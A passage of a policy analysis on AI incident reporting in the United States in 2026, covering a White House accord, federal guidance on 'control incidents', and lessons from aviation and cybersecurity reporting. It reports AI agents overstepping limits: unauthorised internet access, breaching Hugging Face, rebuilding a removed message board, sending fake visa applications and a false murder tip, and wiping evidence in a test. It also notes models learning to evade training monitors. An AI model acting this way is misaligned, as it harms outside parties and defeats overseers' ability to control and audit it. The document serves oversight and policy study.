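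Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in August that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". The record since then mostly supports that claim. The public first learned of all four OpenAI incidents in the table from sources other than OpenAI, namely researchers, Reuters, Hugging Face and the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese. OpenAI did identify itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack, and it had told Services Australia about the incident there before Albanese spoke. But it said nothing about the wiki case until a journalist called, and nobody has shown that it told the RubyGems maintainers anything.

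The quality of the disclosures also seems to depend on how much the public already knew. OpenAI's fullest report covers the one incident that was already front-page news. Its statement on RubyGems, where agents may have tried to steal credentials from strangers, is a couple of sentences long. Smalley and Greig mention two more summer incidents, a failed attempt to breach the US Department of Education's website and the unauthorised copying of public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The public knows far less about either.

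The Australian episode also shows a limit of informal engagement. OpenAI had regular contact with US officials in 2026. It later admitted that it should have told the Australian government in mid-August, but it instead wrote to a public mailbox. A company's good relationship with one government doesn't help other governments, and AI agents on the internet can act outside the countries whose officials the company knows.

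### Incidents that nobody disclosed

The table contains only incidents that someone detected, traced to a developer and made public. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent ones through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government testers, and infers that the reporting laws have important gaps. California confirmed this for Hugging Face, but the general inference is a little too broad. Neither California nor the AI Office has to publish individual reports, so incidents that companies reported properly could also be missing from the public record.

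The missing incidents probably differ from the known ones. The RubyGems agents left their developer's initials in hundreds of package names, and the murder tip came to light because Anthropic went back through its records. If an agent broke into a small company with no security team and left no signature, and its developer kept poor logs, the incident would not appear in any table. The known incidents may be those in which the agents were clumsier or the companies looked hardest.

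For the same reason, the table is a poor guide to which developer is safest. Every row concerns OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and xAI may be absent because their agents behaved better, because they ran fewer risky tests, or because they found problems and didn't disclose them. KQED raises the unanswered question of how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that "decided not to mention it".

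## Can the White House make reporting compulsory without a new law?

No federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the government about the incidents of 2026. Between September and December, the White House tried to fill this gap without going to Congress. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the administration's unpublished framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach was one such incident. Officials kept the framework secret, so the companies that had seen it were essentially relying on their memory of what it said.

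### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

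The one-page accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, and stops them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

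None of these layers involves telling the government anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, and a company could keep all four promises without mentioning an incident to an official. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the president described the approach as "self-policing".

Trump also called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An accord can't exempt such meetings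 from antitrust law, though Congress could.

### The statement of 9 October

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They have 120 days to make recommendations. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or 12 February if it began with the adoption of the Force's charter on 15 October.

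On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip, the Force said that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage was not optional. It called this a critical national security duty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report. Clayton demanded that Anthropic be immediately and fully transparent with everyone affected and with the public. The Force also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and said that it would not tolerate late notification. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

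The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October, six days after officials told companies that they must report. It asked Michael to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

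### What counts as a control incident

The next day, NIST (through its testing centre CAISSI), the NSA and CISA published the most detailed federal guidance so far on AI incidents. It consists of ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act as it did. It defines a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

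The definition doesn't require harm, and Hoefer points out that an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. That makes the federal definition much broader than the one in California's SB 53. It would very probably have covered the OpenAI agents' first unauthorised access to the internet in May, while California officials decided that SB 53 did not cover even the breach of Hugging Face. The word "implicit" also matters in cases like the false murder tip, where Anthropic had not told the model to stay away from forms, presumably because nobody had thought to.

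The visa case can also illustrate a near miss. Suppose the model had found the real State Department form and filled it in, but a filter had blocked the submission. The department would have received nothing, so only the developer could have reported the attempt.

The definition excludes some serious events. If an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 would not count for the same reason. If spies steal a model's weights, the theft is an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the model is the target, not the source.

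TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects to the exclusion of prompt injection. Whether an outsider instructed the agent makes little difference to a company whose systems it has entered. The distinction is still useful to a developer, because a model that misbehaves on its own needs a different fix from one that an outsider can hijack. But an investigator may need weeks to tell the two apart, and a developer would usually rather blame an attacker. Michael's reporting system could avoid this problem, since it would also cover hacks and jailbreaks.

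### What companies should preserve, investigate and share

Agents can destroy evidence, so the agencies want logs that are tamper-resistant, time-stamped and out of the agents' reach. The logs should be complete enough to reconstruct what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote out. After an incident, a company should also keep the model's weights, earlier versions saved during training, the test environment, and a record of any actions the safeguards rejected. Rejected actions are easy to overlook, but they show what an agent was trying to do before it found something that worked.

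People should verify the key facts of an investigation. If a company uses AI models to help, some should come from a different family than the model under investigation, presumably because related models might share its faults. Investigators should also look for the same failure in similar agents. Before restarting anything, the company should record the risks it accepts and check that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. This check matters because a repair can fail, as one did in July when OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days.

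If a company penalises a model during training only when a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of learning to behave. For incidents during training, the agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which means repairs that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect later.

Companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should also file any reports the law already requires, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA. After that, they can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want companies to tell the public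 as early as feasible, where appropriate.

A report with all this in it would be far more useful than the short statement California requires. The Mitiga executive argues that the guidance still neglects victims. By this account, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga is in the security business, and the complaint is a little unfair because the guidance tells developers to notify victims. But it includes little about how an organisation such as a health ministry could spot an agent on its own servers.

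The practices could gain some legal force indirectly. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, so a plaintiff might challenge a company in court for deleting logs that federal agencies told it to keep. The same article advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations, which can keep the findings out of court. That is sensible legal advice, but following it could also keep the findings from CAISSI.

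### The November advice on liability

The Force met again on 12 November, and this time it proposed an incentive for companies. The fullest account is Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report of a Bloomberg story. An administration official told Bloomberg the Force had recommended that agencies soften their policies on liability for cybersecurity incidents, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Officials thought the agencies' existing standards for regulatory action might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing important information. The limits on liability would last 12 months, with a possible extension.

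The promise to AI companies rests on one unnamed official, and the White House's own statement described protection for a different group. According to CNA's wire report *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the statement said the Force discussed how "critical infrastructure providers" could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Those providers include banks and energy companies, which are more likely to be an agent's victims than its developers. In the same statement, Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Both accounts may be accurate, since the Force could have discussed protection for both groups. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) adds that the White House did not make clear whether notification would be voluntary.

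Either way, the advice would create only a partial safe harbour. Federal agencies can decide not to bring their own cases, but they can't bind private plaintiffs or California, whose attorney general sued OpenAI that same month. The 12-month period is also shorter than the usual five-year time limit for federal civil penalties, so a company would want to know whether a report protects it permanently or only postpones a case until late 2027. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have for decades offered some protection to people who report their own mistakes.

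Bloomberg described the advice as a shift from the administration's earlier threats to punish companies. Both positions are defensible, because a government can punish companies that fail to report and be lenient with those that do, as regulators in other industries are. But the threat of punishment only works if the law requires companies to report.

On 3 December the Force and the six signatories set dates for the accord. By the end of the year, each company will hire an auditor, form an internal team and announce how it plans to implement its internal controls. The last layer is less firm. CNA reports that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the dates CNA lists is for reporting incidents to the government.

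### Was the October statement binding?

A binding duty to report needs a legal authority, a penalty for not complying, a form that specifies what to report, and an office to receive the report. The Commerce Department's January 2024 survey, conducted under the order that Trump later revoked, had all four.

| | Commerce survey, January 2024 | Statement, 9 October 2026 | Guidance, 16 October 2026 |
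|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Defense Production Act | None cited | None needed, since it is voluntary |
| Penalty for not answering | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | None specified | None |
| Form | The bureau's questions | None | Suggested contents |
| Recipient | Bureau of Industry and Security | Left to the system Michael is designing | CAISSI and the NSA |

UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the October announcement included no way to monitor compliance and no sanctions. Without a statute, a White House statement can direct federal agencies but can't create a legal duty for a private company. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authorisation from Congress.

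The Force's own chair, Clayton, seems to have treated the question as open. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that on 17 October, eight days after the statement, he cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which it would not need to do if they already existed.

Scott Kupor has suggested that the government can enforce good behaviour through existing laws. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that the task force plans to work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

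Legal experts doubt that these laws fit, because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Federal anti-hacking law, for instance, mostly punishes people who break into a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. Securities law protects investors, and 20 visa applications that nobody processed probably don't matter to them. The FTC may be best placed to act, because it can sue companies for deceiving the public. It might be able to sue a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one, but the accord contains no such promise.

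A deeper problem with relying on these laws is that they punish the harm an agent causes, not the company's failure to report it. If a prosecutor can charge a company over a break-in that only the company knows about, the company has one more reason not to report it.

### What the White House can do without a statute

The Defense Production Act is the White House's best route to compulsory reporting. The Commerce Department could send frontier developers another mandatory survey, this time with questions about control incidents and near misses, and could go to court if they didn't answer. As with the 2023 order, a permanent duty to report would be easier to challenge than a single survey. The administration has shown that it is willing to use the Act as leverage. In February 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Hegseth Demands Anthropic Let Military Use AI However It Wants*, the Pentagon threatened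 to use it to make Anthropic adapt its model to military needs. A survey would be a much milder use of the Act, but it would revive the method of an order that the White House had called "onerous and unnecessary".

Export controls have already led to something like a reporting duty for one company. When the Commerce Department lifted its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity, and the department could ask other developers for the same promise. The June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so similar orders could affect models that a company uses only internally. But export orders are a crude way to get information, since Anthropic could comply with the June order only by switching both models off for everyone.

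Government contracts can require reporting, and a contractor that doesn't comply can lose the contract. That works only for companies that want to sell to the government. The Pentagon's attempt to use its buying power against Anthropic also showed a legal limit. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced a very broad ban on doing business with the company. The official designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March applied only to the direct provision of government contracts, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, a commentary fiercely critical of the Pentagon.

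After Anthropic's experience, no frontier developer can assume that displeasing the White House is harmless, and a company may well report an incident for that reason alone. But officials can only be displeased about what they know, so a company can also avoid a rebuke by saying nothing. In October, officials publicly rebuked Anthropic over incidents that it had found in its own records and reported itself.

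The administration has also issued an executive order that companies could cite in court against a federal reporting duty. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. It doesn't declare every reporting duty unconstitutional, however, and a confidential report to an official raises fewer free-speech problems than a forced public statement.

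### Flexible, but easy to drop

Clayton defends the administration's approach by arguing that the government needs a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies to stay informed about each step without holding developers back. Clayton also insists that companies are responsible for what their products do, so a company whose product hacks a website can't excuse itself by saying that the agent acted alone.

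The guidance supports this approach better than the October statement does. California wrote its definitions into a statute in 2025, and they covered almost none of the incidents that happened the following summer. The federal agencies were able to study those incidents before writing their definition, which covers most of them. They can also revise it without a legislature. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is still planning to examine what AI-specific reporting should involve. A federal statute passed in October might therefore have fixed the wrong details in place. But this is an argument for flexible definitions, and Congress could allow for those in a law that makes reporting compulsory and lets NIST decide what counts as an incident.

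The case against the administration's approach is that officials can drop such a duty as quickly as they announced it. Only 34 days separated the October warning from the November advice to go easier on companies. Trump had to sign a public revocation to end the 2023 reporting duty, but officials could end the October 2026 duty simply by no longer mentioning it, so a company's lawyers might already reasonably wonder whether it still applies.

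Infobae also cites a simpler objection from The Next Web, a technology news site, which doubts that the industry will volunteer bad news. Companies could prove this wrong by using Michael's system, but outsiders would need to see at least the number of reports to know whether they had.

Congress may try to legislate before the White House acts. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats' oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan is expanding a bill called the FRONTIER Act, and her version would override only less strict state laws. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes,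 so Trahan may have to go ahead without him. Trump could also veto whatever passes.

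## What do aviation and cybersecurity show about compulsory and voluntary reporting?

Other industries have used compulsory and voluntary reporting side by side for decades. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine of them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe every reporting system using the same seven dimensions, which the table applies to aviation's best-known voluntary system, a 2022 US cybersecurity law and California's SB 53.

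| Dimension | Aviation Safety Reporting System | 2022 cybersecurity law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning, and help for victims | Some learning, some accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, crew, controllers and mechanics, to NASA | Critical infrastructure companies, to CISA | Frontier developers, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety | Security | Mostly safety |
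| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses | Substantial incidents | Mostly actual harm |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Removed by NASA | Known to CISA | Known to Cal OES |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | Warnings to other companies | Yearly anonymised summary |

A reporting system's goal affects most of the other choices in its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them. Pilots won't volunteer their errors if they expect a fine, but a regulator that promises never to use their reports against them can't punish anyone with those reports. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal. In the industries they studied, the law generally requires companies to report severe harm,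 often to a regulator. Voluntary channels collect reports of near misses and hazards, ideally through an agency with no power to punish.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. These ratios depend heavily on what counts as a near miss, and nobody knows the ratio for AI. But if it is similar, a law such as SB 53, which mostly requires reports only after someone has been killed or injured, will miss nearly all the evidence.

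Compulsory reporting can also make companies more careful. A 2023 study by Kesari, also cited by Wei and Heim, found that when states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. One possible reason is that companies improved their security to avoid having breaches to report.

### Aviation's two systems

Aircraft operators in the United States must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. The board investigates and makes recommendations, but it can't fine an airline or change a rule. Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to cooperate. The board also lets outside experts and affected companies take part in an investigation, which gives them early access to its findings. Airlines must separately report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation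 Administration (FAA), which can punish them.

The voluntary system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and only just cleared the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. In 2026, OpenAI staff likewise saw agents getting onto the internet without permission more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and no outsider heard about it in time.

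The FAA responded by paying NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976. NASA doesn't let the system's analysts and managers hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

Each report form has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the time, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts then delete anything in the report that could identify the people involved. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask for these reports or use them to punish anyone, and says that NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality.

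The immunity is narrower than people sometimes assume. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and a controller notices. The FAA can investigate using the controller's evidence, and it can record a violation. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
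- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

If someone reports an accident or a crime through NASA's voluntary reporting system, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the reporter's name still on it, so no one can use the system to avoid compulsory reporting.

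NASA says the system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. Airline and air taxi pilots sent about half of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, and private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and others sent the rest. Analysts have issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports, so the system depends on experts who can read through many reports that don't lead to an alert.

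It is harder to show how much safer the system has made flying. NASA says its reports contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and to the origins of the equipment that warns pilots of possible collisions. NASA listed these while celebrating its own programme's anniversary, and it admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. Still, Wei and Heim judge that the reports have provided information unavailable from other sources.

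The same design was much less successful on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Railroad Administration, modelled on the aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022. Some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted, neutral recipient and a promise of confidentiality were not enough to persuade most companies to join, although the number of companies doesn't show how many rail workers the system covered.

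### Voluntary sharing in cybersecurity

Congress tried to encourage voluntary reporting in cybersecurity with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies that share technical details of attacks get protections including an exemption from antitrust law and confidential treatment of what they give the government. The next year, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set up a free service for companies and agencies to exchange these details automatically.

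The number of participants in the service fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The number outside the federal government fell from 252 to 87. The volume of information also depended on very few participants. It fell from 9.9 million items in 2021 to about 810,000 in 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped sharing, and recovered to 10.3 million in 2024, mainly because one cybersecurity company joined. That company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants.

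The inspector general partly blamed CISA for not recruiting enough. Lack of interest may also have played a part. When the auditors asked 135 participants for their opinion of the service, ten replied, all of whom found it useful.

This service is only one way of sharing information, so its decline doesn't prove that companies stopped talking to the government. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, credits the 2015 law with helping the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telecoms networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the hackers, and the government shared what it learned with 80 other countries. The example is a good one, even though the firm advises large companies that like the law. It resembles the cryptography disclosures of 2026, in which companies also had a strong reason to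 want the government's help.

Sharing this kind of information is also easier than admitting a failure. For example, a company can pass on an attacker's internet address without saying whether the attacker got in.

Even this voluntary system needed a statute, because an agency can't by itself exempt companies from antitrust law or protect them from private lawsuits. The statute expired on 30 September 2025. Congress renewed it retroactively in February 2026 and has since extended it only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations want it to last until 2035, because companies share faster when they are sure of their legal position. By that reasoning, the White House's November advice to be more lenient on liability for 12 months, with no statute behind it, is a weak incentive for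 AI companies.

### The 2022 law that has yet to take effect

Two attacks convinced Congress that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major incidents. Hackers got into many organisations through a SolarWinds software update, and in 2021 another group's attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the matter more urgent. In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which gives companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

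More than four and a half years later, companies still don't have to do either. The law lets CISA define which companies and incidents are covered, and the duties begin only when CISA's rule takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for a final rule. It then missed its own targets of May and September 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

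The definitions caused much of the trouble. Under the proposal, the law would cover any company in 16 sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones, such as certain hospitals. A security executive told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that this meant about 316,000 organisations. Many already report to someone else. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Companies and members of Congress objected that the proposal was too broad, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says it is still unclear how CISA will respond.

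California wrote the definitions into SB 53, which let the law take effect within months but left gaps that the incidents of 2026 exposed. Congress gave CISA the freedom to get the definitions right, but received no reports while the agency worked on them. CISA's job was harder than writing a rule for frontier AI would be, because its one rule had to cover dams, banks and hospitals. Officials writing a frontier AI rule could consult every developer in a week.

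### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Aviation has a permanent body to investigate accidents, and President Biden ordered a similar body for cybersecurity in 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in February 2022, with members from government and private companies. They were volunteers with no power to regulate or enforce anything, as SecurityWeek notes. The board existed only by presidential order and could not compel anyone to give it documents. In April 2023 its leaders were already asking Congress for a statute and subpoena power, according to *Cyber Safety Review Board leaders discuss progress, next steps* (Friedman, 2023).

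The board still achieved a good deal. Its third and best-known investigation concerned Chinese hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and blamed a series of security failures at Microsoft. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) reports that Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue the board raised and promised to act on all the recommendations that applied to the company.

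Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate. The victims included senior American officials, the government is one of its largest customers, and the attack was already public. A company might be less helpful over an incident that had stayed out of the news.

On 20 January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The acting secretary's memo cited a commitment to ending "the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation into how Salt Typhoon had got into at least nine telecoms companies. Also on 20 January, Trump revoked the order that had required AI companies to report. In February a senior official said the department would bring the board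 back "at the right time", but by the end of May it had not, and four Democratic senators wrote to complain.

Some people who wanted the board to continue also criticized it. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board* mentions complaints that it did not explain how it chose incidents or members, and a Republican committee chairman thought its structure held it back. CFR's *Cyber Safety Review Board* includes testimony from a witness who had worked in both aviation and cybersecurity. The witness wanted a full-time, independent board with more than five staff and a subpoena power that it would rarely use. A company has a reason to hand over records voluntarily if it knows the board can demand them. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argued a year before the dismissals that Congress should establish the board in law, partly to protect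 it from political calculation.

### What compulsory reporting misses

A legal duty doesn't guarantee that incidents are reported, and missing reports are hard to count because an unreported incident usually leaves no public record. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the medical device reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires them to. Regulators would therefore see very little without the duty, but the estimate doesn't measure how many faulty devices nobody reported.

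Kesari's research on data breaches comes closer to measuring the gap. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, on the reasonable assumption that thieves couldn't read it. But companies also used the exemption, perhaps legally, when thieves had stolen the key along with the data. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this loophole. This is an indirect measure because it counts complaints rather than missing reports, but it suggests that one badly drafted exemption had hidden a substantial problem.

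Some car makers went further when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was unclear about which documents on defects they had to hand over. They denied that any defect existed, answered questions in misleading language or insisted that a fault had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled cars for the same faults that officials had identified. SB 53's wording on deception by a model leaves similar room for argument.

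Companies can also limit what there is to report. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records of an incident. An AI developer, for example, could delete logs early or ask staff not to write down their suspicions.

Officials can learn more about what they are missing when several groups can see the same event. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. A bird strike is hard to hide because the pilot, the mechanic and airport staff may all notice it. The short delays over Hugging Face and the British test in 2026 fit this pattern.

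More reports don't necessarily mean more danger. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a high raw count may reflect either a harmful AI system or a widely used one. Officials who rank developers by their reported incidents will also discourage them from looking for incidents.

### How far AI resembles these industries

Because there are few frontier developers, a legal reporting duty is easier to administer, but aviation's kind of confidentiality is harder to copy. When NASA deletes a pilot's name and airline from a report, any of thousands of people could have written it. Only a handful of companies could have sent a report about an agent that escaped from a test environment during the training of a very large model, and a competitor could probably guess which one.

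Individual employees could still report in confidence, as pilots do. But the FAA attracts reports by sparing pilots a penalty it could otherwise impose, and AI engineers have no government licence to lose. They are more likely to worry about how their employer will react, which a regulator's promise of leniency doesn't address. Wei and Heim add that the FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

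They also doubt that AI companies would join a voluntary system, because competition discourages them from sharing details of their models and data. That was a fair prediction in 2025, but it looks slightly too strong after OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures in 2026.

A voluntary system also needs a recipient that companies trust. Like NASA, CAISSI, the government's testing centre, can't fine anyone, and federal guidance already invites developers to report near misses to it. But NASA keeps pilots' names from the FAA, and after the SI Force's public rebuke of Anthropic in October, a developer would want a similar barrier between CAISSI and the White House. But Wei and Heim say the FAA's success depends on a highly collaborative relationship with the industry, which in AI might lead to regulatory capture.

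AI changes much faster than aircraft. The sterile cockpit rule came five years after NASA's reporting system opened, and it still makes sense because pilots still have to concentrate when they land. A lesson about one AI model's behaviour may be out of date within months, once the company replaces the model. Lessons about the setup around a model should last longer, because a test environment that lets an agent reach the internet will be a problem for the next model as well. The speed of change is a reason to collect near misses early and in large numbers, and it makes a delay like CISA's especially harmful.

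Pilots usually know when they have flown at the wrong height, and a controller may see it on radar. But an AI developer may not know what its agents have done, and the agents may hide it. In the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, agents wiped evidence of their actions. Cybersecurity is the better comparison here because intruders also hide what they do. The hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Aviation's best remedy for missing evidence is the flight recorder, which airliners must carry and the crew can't edit. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that AI developers keep similar records, in logs that agents can't reach, but doesn't require it.

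The need for secrecy limits how far AI can follow aviation in publishing safety reports. NASA puts reports without names in a database that anyone can search, so an airline in another country can learn from an American pilot's mistake. Wei and Heim explain that telling people about a safety hazard helps everyone avoid it, while telling them about a security flaw may help attackers. An AI incident can involve both. For example, an account of how an agent broke out of its test environment may warn other developers, but it also describes a working attack. Publishing the account is much less dangerous once the flaw has been fixed. The weaknesses in cryptography that companies disclosed in December may take years to fix, so officials have a stronger case for keeping those details secret. But the Cyber Safety Review Board was still able to publish a detailed account of a Chinese intelligence operation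 against senior American officials, and it named the company whose mistakes had made the operation possible.

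## How should a reporting duty be written and checked?

Legislators who want a better reporting duty than California's SB 53 can work from several drafts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, covers only reporting. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, also provides for audits and emergency powers.

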